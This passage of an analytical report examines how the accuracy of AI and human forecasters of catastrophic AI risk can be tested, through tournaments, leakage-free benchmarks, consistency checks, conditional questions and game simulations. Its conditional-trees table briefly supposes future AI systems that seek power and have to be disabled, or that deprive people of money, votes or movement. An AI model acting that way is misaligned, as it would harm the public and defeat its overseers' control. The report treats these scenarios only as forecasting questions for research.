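| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
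| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The last interval is calculated from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports for the summer. The summer gap is the smallest so far, but its interval is wider than the spring one, so the spring result is more precise evidence of near parity. A difference of a few percent in either direction is still possible. The large human lead of early 2025 is gone, and Good Judgment's July remark that the Pros had always won by a large margin is out of date.

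Nine of the ten individual Pros beat every bot in the spring, and four did so in the summer. The spring bots did slightly better than the Pros on questions with numerical answers but slightly worse on yes-or-no questions, the usual format for catastrophe forecasts. These differences come from small samples (99 questions in all), and the questions resolved within months.

The Metaculus Cup is a forecasting tournament open to anyone. *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (Guild of Scientific Troubadours, 2025) quotes a news report that a system from the company Mantic came eighth out of 549 in a 2025 Cup, the first bot to reach the top ten. A system from Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Cup. According to de Neufville, who works with Preseen, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first, on 20 August, when it was still under way.

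These rankings are weaker evidence than the contest with the Pros because the 2025 Cup had only 60 questions and most of the people in it were amateurs. De Neufville himself compares such results to exhibition matches. The rankings do show that AI systems can do well on new questions against people who are free to use any tools.

### Why tests on past events overstate skill

Many earlier claims of superhuman forecasting came from tests on events that had already happened. In 2024, for example, the Center for AI Safety's *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* claimed that a bot based on GPT-4o forecast better than experienced human forecasters and about as well as crowds of them. The forecasting researcher Danny Halawi then tested the bot on a different set of questions and could not reproduce the result.

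Information about the outcome can leak into these tests through a model's training as well as its search results. Developers publish a cutoff date for a model's training data, but Karger and colleagues note that these dates are often estimates and that later stages of training can add newer information. Telling a model to ignore what it has learned about the outcome does not solve the problem, because it can't reliably separate that information from the rest of what it has learned.

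A little leakage can change a ranking. Suppose a system would average a Brier score of 0.120 without leakage, but it finds the answer to one question in ten and scores zero on those. Its measured average would then be 0.108. The superforecasters in Bridgewater's test scored 0.111, so the system would appear to beat them despite being less accurate.

Leakage is especially misleading for long-range forecasts. *LLMs as professional forecasters* (2025) had a language model imitate the economists in a regular US survey, using the data available at the time. The model was often more accurate than the economists, particularly at medium and long range. The paper argues that models can avoid people's biases, so this could be real skill. But leakage would produce the same pattern, because people's forecasts get worse at longer range, while a model trained on text about the outcome can be equally accurate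 at any range. Only forecasts of future quarters can rule out leakage.

ForecastBench and the Metaculus contests avoid the problem by using questions about future events. But researchers have to wait for the answers, which limits what these tests can show about catastrophic risk.

### Small probabilities

The Brier score's weakness with small probabilities, described earlier, also affects these comparisons. Suppose an AI system gives 6% to events whose true probability is 2%, a threefold difference like the one between AIRO's forecast and the expert panel's. This worsens its expected Brier score on those questions by 0.04², or 0.0016. That is about a third of the gap between Cassi's system and the superforecasters. A system could therefore exaggerate every small risk threefold and still match the superforecasters overall.

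Researchers would have to look at low forecasts separately to check their calibration. The published ForecastBench and FutureEval results do not report calibration for forecasts below 5% or below 1%, but the data for a rough check exist. According to Dominus, some AI systems have answered about 3,000 market questions that have since resolved, and roughly half of all market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%.

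If a system gave a 1% chance to each of 1,000 independent events, about ten should happen. If 30 happened, its forecasts were clearly too low. If it gave each event a 0.1% chance, about one should happen, but there is an 8% chance of three or more even if the forecasts are right. Many of the questions also depend on the same wars, elections and markets, so they provide less evidence than 1,000 independent ones would. Such a check could reveal a large bias at 1%, but it could not show whether AIRO's first-year forecast of 0.01% is sensible.

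The way developers tune their systems may make this worse. In Metaculus's bot tournament of fall 2025, 38% of the winning bots had a fixed minimum and maximum for their probabilities. These limits are sensible in a contest, where one confident mistake can wipe out a season's gains. But a bot that can't go below 1%, for example, will overestimate every smaller risk.

Good calibration overall can also hide errors on particular subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The crowds' forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas. AI forecasters have answered far fewer distinct questions, so a similar breakdown by subject would be much less precise for them.

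### Forecasts more than a year ahead

ForecastBench asks for forecasts up to ten years ahead, but it started in July 2024, so its first three-year forecasts will resolve in July 2027 and its first ten-year forecasts in 2034. Good Judgment notes that the results so far come mostly from the shortest periods. None can yet come from forecasts made much more than two years ahead. There is no evidence of how accurate AI forecasters are when forecasting as far ahead as 2050, the date of AIRO's 6% forecast.

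The three-year results in 2027 will be a limited guide to current AI forecasters, because they will measure models from 2024 that developers have since replaced. If newer models are better at long-range forecasting, it will take just as long to measure that. Researchers can still use the results to learn, for example, how quickly accuracy falls as forecasts reach further ahead, and whether it falls faster for AI than for the superforecasters who answered the same questions.

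### Conditional questions and AI progress

AI models did worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year ago. Alexander writes that the models did not seem to fully understand what a conditional question was. Current models may be much better, but there are no published scores for them yet. The institute is working on a new test and expects better measurements within months.

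ForecastBench originally included questions that let researchers calculate conditional forecasts. Karger and colleagues paired events and asked models for the probability of every combination. If a model puts the chance of a recession at 20% and the chance of both a recession and a record stock market at 2%, its probability of a record given a recession is 2/20, or 10%. The human forecasters did not answer the paired questions because their time was too expensive, so there are no human answers to compare with the models' answers.

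Conditional forecasts also produce results slowly, because a forecast can be tested only if its condition comes true. In AIRO's conditional forecasts, each model assumes that AI's top score will pass a level that the model gave it only a 25% chance of passing. About three-quarters of these forecasts will never be tested, even if the models judge AI progress perfectly.

Policymakers usually want to know whether an action would change the risk, which is a harder question. Alexander suggests that AI systems could approach it by making separate forecasts for many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a human panel but feasible for an AI system. At least one company already tries something similar, but no study has measured how well it works.

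There is little evidence on how well AI forecasters predict AI progress, and it is not encouraging. Alexander writes that top AI forecasters have underestimated AI's advances, as top human forecasters have, and cites the 5% forecast for a Millennium Prize problem as an example. FutureEval includes questions about AI, but the spring analysis breaks down the bots' results by format, not by subject.

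AIRO's models forecast a top score of 176 on the Epoch Capabilities Index on 10 March 2027, which will be a small test of their accuracy. If the actual score is far higher, the models will have underestimated AI progress, as the human panels did, and their forecasts of catastrophe may be too low for the same reason. AIRO repeats the forecast every week, so it should have dozens of such results by the end of 2027, though forecasts made a week apart will mostly be right or wrong together.

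## Tests that do not wait for a catastrophe

Nobody can score a forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2050 until much later, but researchers can look for signs of a bad forecaster now. Cooke's seed questions and the hidden benchmark scores in *Scalable Delphi* are two ways to do this. Researchers can also check a forecaster's answers against other people's answers, the rules of probability, events due sooner, or events in a simulated world.

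### Predicting other forecasters

The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes how organizers recruit people with good forecasting records, split them into separate teams, and pay each person for predicting the other team's median answer. If everyone expects the other team to research a question carefully, the best way to predict its answer is to do the same research and report the result.

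Karger and colleagues tested this in June 2021 with ten questions on topics such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather, which resolved at the end of that month. They randomly divided 1,284 people into three groups. In one group, the five most accurate people won $100 each. In another, the prizes went to the five whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the third, a lottery decided the winners. The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations from the lottery group's average, so lower is better.

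| Group | Error of best guesses | Error of whole ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Paid for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People paid for matching the panel made best guesses as good as those of people paid for accuracy, but their ranges were slightly worse. Both groups did better than the lottery group. But the superforecasters on the panel were competing for accuracy, so their answers were tied to real outcomes. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) objects that the test is therefore closer to scoring people against a stand-in for the truth than to having two teams predict each other. When two teams predict each other's answers about AI catastrophe, neither team's answers are tied to an outcome.

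Participants in the 2022 tournament also predicted what superforecasters and experts would say, and those who did this well gave lower estimates of every risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives the figures for human extinction from any cause by 2100. Among superforecasters, the fifth who predicted others' answers best estimated 0.4%, and the fifth who predicted them worst estimated 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

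Participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts may have given lower risk estimates because people who understand both sides' arguments end up less worried. Another possible explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do. Most participants gave low estimates, so someone who believed the risk was 32% and assumed others agreed would have predicted their forecasts badly, whatever the true risk was. The tournament's later results give the first explanation little support. If people who predict others well were also more accurate in general, the most accurate short-run forecasters should have given lower risk estimates too, but the correlation between short-run accuracy and risk estimates was close to zero. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to keep checking whether skill at predicting others is an early sign of long-range accuracy.

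The main danger is that the method rewards conformity. Karger and colleagues model a forecaster who gives weight *α* to being right and weight *π* to the prize for matching others. If her own estimate is *q* and she expects the others to say *m*, her best answer is

$$\frac{\alpha q + \pi m}{\alpha + \pi} .$$

If a forecaster believes the risk is 10%, expects the others to say 2%, and cares equally about reporting her own belief and winning the prize for predicting theirs, she should report 6%. If the prize matters three times as much to her, she should report 4%. This conflict never arises in the paper's model, because each forecaster's evidence is unbiased and is also her best guide to what the others will say. The scoring would not penalize an error that everyone shares, since the members of a field that underestimates a risk threefold can still predict each other perfectly.

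The paper suggests using large teams to make it less likely that only one person has a piece of evidence. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so a forecaster who has found it can safely use it. Larger teams don't help a forecaster who reads the same articles as everyone else and draws a different conclusion.

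The method's advantage is that it works on questions that never resolve. Karger and colleagues had two teams of a dozen strong forecasters predict each other's estimates of how 13 policies or bundles of policies would change US deaths from COVID-19. Their paper *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes judging policies for reducing existential risk the same way.

### Probabilities that contradict each other

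Some forecasting errors are visible before the outcome is known. If a forecaster gives each of two candidates a 60% chance of winning the same election, someone can bet against both and make money whoever wins. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses the size of this guaranteed profit to measure how badly AI forecasts break the rules of probability. It defines ten checks and counts a check as failed if the contradiction is at least as bad as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance.

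The table shows four of the checks. The middle columns give the correlation, across forecasters, between contradictions and the Brier score. A high correlation means that models with more contradictions tended to be less accurate.

| Rule | Correlation, market questions | Correlation, news questions | Failures by OpenAI's o1-mini, market questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58% |
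| Two wordings of A get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 | 56% |
| If A implies B, P(A) is at most P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 | 27% |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% |

Of the ten checks, the one on conditional probabilities best predicted accuracy. All ten combined had correlations of 0.62 and 0.49 with the Brier score, only slightly higher than those for the models' error rates on MMLU (0.55 and 0.38), so most of the checks may be measuring general ability. The conditional check looks better than that, but this could be chance, because it is the best of ten and few models were tested.

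A forecaster with no skill can pass several of the checks, including the first two in the table, by always answering 50%. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove one kind of contradiction, the forecasts did not reliably become more accurate or more consistent in other ways.

Their pass mark is also lenient for rare events. Under their formula, a model could assign a 2% probability to a catastrophe and 94.5% to no catastrophe, which implies a 5.5% risk, and still pass. A test of catastrophic risk forecasts would need a much stricter pass mark.

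*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies from 2025 that tested whether models update their probabilities as Bayes' theorem requires. It also cites BayesBench, a 2026 test in which the researchers specify how likely each piece of evidence is, so they can calculate the exact probability a model should give after seeing it.

### A check on the LEAP panel

The same rules apply to people. LEAP's experts forecast an AI-caused catastrophe under slow and rapid AI progress as well as overall. If these were the only two possibilities, the overall risk would be an average of the other two, and the weight on rapid progress would be

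$$w = \frac{\text{overall} - \text{slow}}{\text{rapid} - \text{slow}} .$$

| Catastrophe by | Slow | Rapid | Overall | Implied chance of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% | 24% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% | 25% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% | 38% |

Both scenarios describe progress up to 2030, so the chance of rapid progress should be the same in every row. Instead it rises from 25% to 38%, which looks like a contradiction.

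The figures can be consistent because LEAP also has a moderate scenario. Suppose the weights are 28% for slow progress, 49% for moderate and 23% for rapid, the averages from the panel's first wave. The overall figures then fit if the risk under moderate progress is about 0.1% by 2030, 1.2% by 2050 and 4.4% by 2100. Each of these lies between the slow and rapid figures, so one person could believe all of them. That view would be slightly odd, because moderate progress would be hardly more dangerous than slow progress until 2050 and much more dangerous afterwards.

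Medians cause a separate problem. Three panelists might agree that progress will be either rapid or slow, with a 25% chance that it is rapid.

| | Slow | Rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panelist A | 0% | 12% | 3% |
| Panelist B | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| Panelist C | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Median | 1% | 5% | 3% |

Each of the three panelists is consistent and puts the chance of rapid progress at 25%, but the medians imply 50%. This can happen because the median answers to different questions may come from different panelists. A fair check therefore has to use each panelist's own answers. The Forecasting Research Institute has these, since it used them to calculate AI's share of each respondent's total risk estimate.

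### Questions that should change people's minds

Some events in the next few years should make a sensible person more or less worried about AI. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for such events by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would change this estimate and had at least a 10% chance of happening. The researchers offered $1,000 for the most valuable questions and turned the interview answers into 75 forecasting questions.

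Eight superforecasters, all skeptical about AI risk, spent about a minute on each question. The researchers narrowed the list to 13, on which the superforecasters spent around 20 minutes each, while 11 concerned experts answered a few apiece. (A later survey added two more questions for the superforecasters.) The researchers then calculated how much of a person's uncertainty about extinction the answer to each question should remove:

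$$1-\frac{P(c)\,H(U\mid c)+P(\lnot c)\,H(U\mid \lnot c)}{H(U)} .$$

Here *U* is extinction by AI, *c* is a yes to the nearer-term question, and *H* is the logarithmic score a person expects for an honest forecast. A question would score 100% if its answer would settle whether AI causes extinction, and zero if its answer would leave the forecast unchanged.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
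|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people and the world's response fails to reduce the risk | 6.3% | not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems keep many people from their money, voting or moving freely | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| By 2050, developers have to disable a costly AI system that seeks power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| By 2070, there is still no AGI that passes tests of alignment | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| By 2030, AI passes a demanding Turing test (a popular Metaculus question) | 0.3% | 0.2% |

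The superforecasters gave higher ratings to events in which AI does visible harm, while the experts cared more about alignment. By the superforecasters' ratings, the new questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting websites. For later years they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could be due to chance.

These averages depend heavily on individual people. One superforecaster put extinction at 0.1%, gave the event in the second row a 0.5% chance, and would raise the extinction estimate to 10% if that event happened. The formula gives this person a score of 25%. The other seven people's scores must have averaged about 0.5%, and three of them would not have changed their estimates. No difference between individual questions on the shortlist was statistically significant.

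The questions have a more basic limit as a test of forecasters, because they can score only the forecast of each event. The superforecasters gave the event in the second row an average chance of 16%, and the experts gave it 37%. If it happens by 2030, the result would favor the experts by 2.3 to 1, and otherwise it would favor the superforecasters by 1.3 to 1. But nobody can score the claim that the event makes extinction ten or a hundred times as likely, and most of the disagreement about AI risk is over claims like that.

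People can at least check whether forecasters change their estimates as they said they would. If someone said in 2023 that they would become much more worried after a certain event, and they don't when it happens, they either misjudged their own reasoning or learned something else in the meantime. The researchers suggest checking this as the questions resolve in 2030. Some estimates have already changed for other reasons. Between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, two superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The researchers couldn't tell whether the increases came from the news or from the work of thinking through 16 combinations of events.

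### From small harms to large ones

Forecasts of smaller harms can be checked against what happens. For example, LEAP's experts forecast the losses from cybercrime that Americans report to the FBI, which came to nearly $21 billion in 2025. Their median forecast for 2026 was $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. A result of $60 billion would count against the panel's understanding of AI-assisted crime, but it would be much weaker evidence about whether AI could kill 800 million people.

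To get from one to the other, a forecaster needs a rule for how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. A common choice is a power law. Among events that kill at least 50 people, the share that kill at least *x* is then

$$\left(\frac{50}{x}\right)^{\alpha} .$$

The table shows what this implies for a catastrophe of 800 million deaths.

| α | A tenfold rise in deaths makes events rarer by a factor of | Share of events that become catastrophes |
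|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 1 in 145 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 1 in 110,000 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 in 16 million |

If 25 AI accidents had happened and the best estimate of *α* from their death tolls were 0.5, the standard error would be *α*/√25, or 0.1, and values from about 0.3 to 0.7 would fit the data. The risk per accident could then be anywhere from 1 in 145 to 1 in 110,000, so even a decent record of small disasters would leave the forecast very uncertain.

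This also assumes that one process produces disasters of every size. The panel's experts don't seem to believe this. They gave a 62% chance of the smaller harm event by 2050 and a 2% chance of a catastrophe. A power law fits both figures only if *α* is about 0.23, which would make an event with ten times the deaths only 1.7 times as rare. The experts more likely expect small and large disasters to have different causes. The cyberattacks and infrastructure faults that they expected to cause the smaller event seem unlikely to kill a tenth of humanity.

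Society's reaction to smaller disasters also matters. If they lead to protective rules, as some panelists expected, a run of them might make a catastrophe less likely. The superforecasters in the conditional trees study considered the opposite case, in which a million deaths are followed by a useless response. They gave this a 6% chance of happening by 2050. On average, it would multiply their estimates of the probability of extinction by 23, though one person's very large change accounts for much of that.

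Risk models are another way to study events that nobody has seen, because researchers can separately observe some of the steps that could lead to them. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that AI systems can fail in ways that hide the error, so researchers may miss some of the failures they need to count.

### Rerunning history in a game

Researchers can restart a computer game from the same saved position, which they can't do with real events. *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) and two papers from the Forecasting Research Institute use Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, to test AI forecasters. In 2017, IARPA proposed a program based on a similar idea, in which people would forecast games from written reports.

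Forecasters easily confuse conditional questions with causal ones. Karger and colleagues give the example of mask mandates. Someone who thinks mandates save lives may still predict more deaths in places that have them, because governments introduce mandates when an epidemic is bad. That forecast is conditional on a mandate, whereas a causal forecast estimates what the mandate itself does. In a game, researchers can separate the two questions by rerunning it from a saved position with one thing changed.

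In *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, June 2026), AI models read a report on a game at turn 60 and forecast what would happen up to 210 turns later. In some copies of the game, the researchers switched one civilization's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. All nine models coped with these changes to some degree. As a control, the researchers gave one model a conditional question with no real change in it, and its Brier score hardly changed (0.165, against 0.169 without the extra wording). In a pilot, ten people did about as well as they would have by giving every outcome the same probability.

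The institute's November version runs each saved position 1,000 times with different random events. If a city burns down in 15 of those runs, the true probability that it burns down is about 1.5%. Researchers can then compare a forecast directly with that probability instead of waiting for many similar events.

Lee and colleagues studied forecasts of rare events in Micropolis, an open-source version of the city game *SimCity*. On 940 questions with true probabilities of 5% or less, the true probabilities averaged 1.5%, but the average forecasts of 24 AI models ranged from 5% to 30%. Every model was less accurate than answering 5% to every question would have been. More capable models overestimated the probabilities by less.

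Part of the AI models' apparent overestimation of rare disasters comes from how the researchers picked the questions. If half of all cities have a 1% risk of fire and half have 39%, and the reports don't show which is which, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would say 20% every time. For the safe cities alone, that estimate would be twenty times too high. The models were in a similar position because they saw only a written report, while the true probabilities came from the full state of the game. The researchers also ran most models with as little reasoning as each allowed, so AIRO's models, which do their own research, may do much better.

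By contrast, the models underestimated quantities that can grow. In Freeciv forecasts made 150 turns ahead, 56% of outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentile, when only 25% should have. Lee and colleagues found the same mistake with real data on American measles outbreaks from 1928 to 1962, where 82% of outcomes exceeded the 75th percentile of forecasts made 20 weeks ahead. A model could therefore overestimate the chance of a named AI catastrophe and still underestimate how far it would spread once it had begun.

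Conditional forecasts were poor. When told one fact about a game's future, models usually moved their forecasts in the right direction where the fact mattered (86% to 94% of the time), but by the wrong amount, and on average the forecasts were no better than before. Models did better at predicting how vaccination would change a simulated epidemic. All 23 that answered every question beat a rule that ignored the vaccine. But in forecasting the epidemic without vaccination, only seven of 24 beat a standard set of epidemic equations that anyone could have run using the report.

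Li and colleagues found a more worrying weakness. They made real changes to saved Freeciv games, such as altering a treasury or a civilization's character, and also made placebo changes that should have had almost no effect. They scored each model by

$$1-\frac{\sum|\text{predicted effect}-\text{actual effect}|}{\sum|\text{actual effect}|} .$$

Predicting no effect scores zero. If a change adds 10 units to a treasury and a model predicts 25, the model scores −0.5. In the main setting, nine of eleven models scored below −0.3, so they would have done better by predicting no effect every time. Their predictions shifted as much in response to placebos as to real changes. Models that were good at ordinary forecasts weren't consistently good at predicting the effects of changes.

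AIRO's models forecast that the risk of catastrophe by 2030 would be 1.42 times as high if AI progress were faster. Part of that increase may be meaningless if the models react to a condition simply because it is stated. Researchers could check by asking the same models to assume something irrelevant, such as a small change in the price of copper, and seeing whether the forecast rises.

The games are much simpler than the world, and models have probably read about all of them in training. Scores on the November tests correlate strongly with rankings on two real forecasting leaderboards (0.90 and 0.86) but only weakly with ForecastBench (0.37). After the researchers controlled for general ability, none of these correlations was clearly different from zero. Alexander argues that the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting may still be similar in games and in reality, even though reality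 is harder. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it, and the opponents in Freeciv follow fixed rules, unlike governments facing an AI disaster.

### Which failures would count most

A large contradiction between one forecaster's answers about catastrophe should count most. No future event could make both answers right, and the mistake is in the forecast people want to use. Such a contradiction doesn't show whether the true risk is higher or lower. Small contradictions mean little, since even o1-mini failed many of Paleka and colleagues' checks.

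Repeated bad forecasts of smaller AI harms are the next strongest evidence against a forecaster, because they are mistakes about real events that AI caused. The forecaster could still be right about the largest harms, which may have other causes. A wrong answer on an early indicator is weaker evidence, since each indicator resolves only once and an event that a good forecaster gives a 37% chance will still often happen.

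Failures in simulated worlds are easy to measure but hard to apply to forecasts about the real world. A model's mistakes about fires in a toy city are a poor reason to dismiss its forecast of AI risk, but its conditional forecasts are hard to trust if it reacts to placebos. Failing to predict what other forecasters will say is the weakest evidence against a forecaster, because someone who sees a danger that everyone else has missed may fail that test and still be right.
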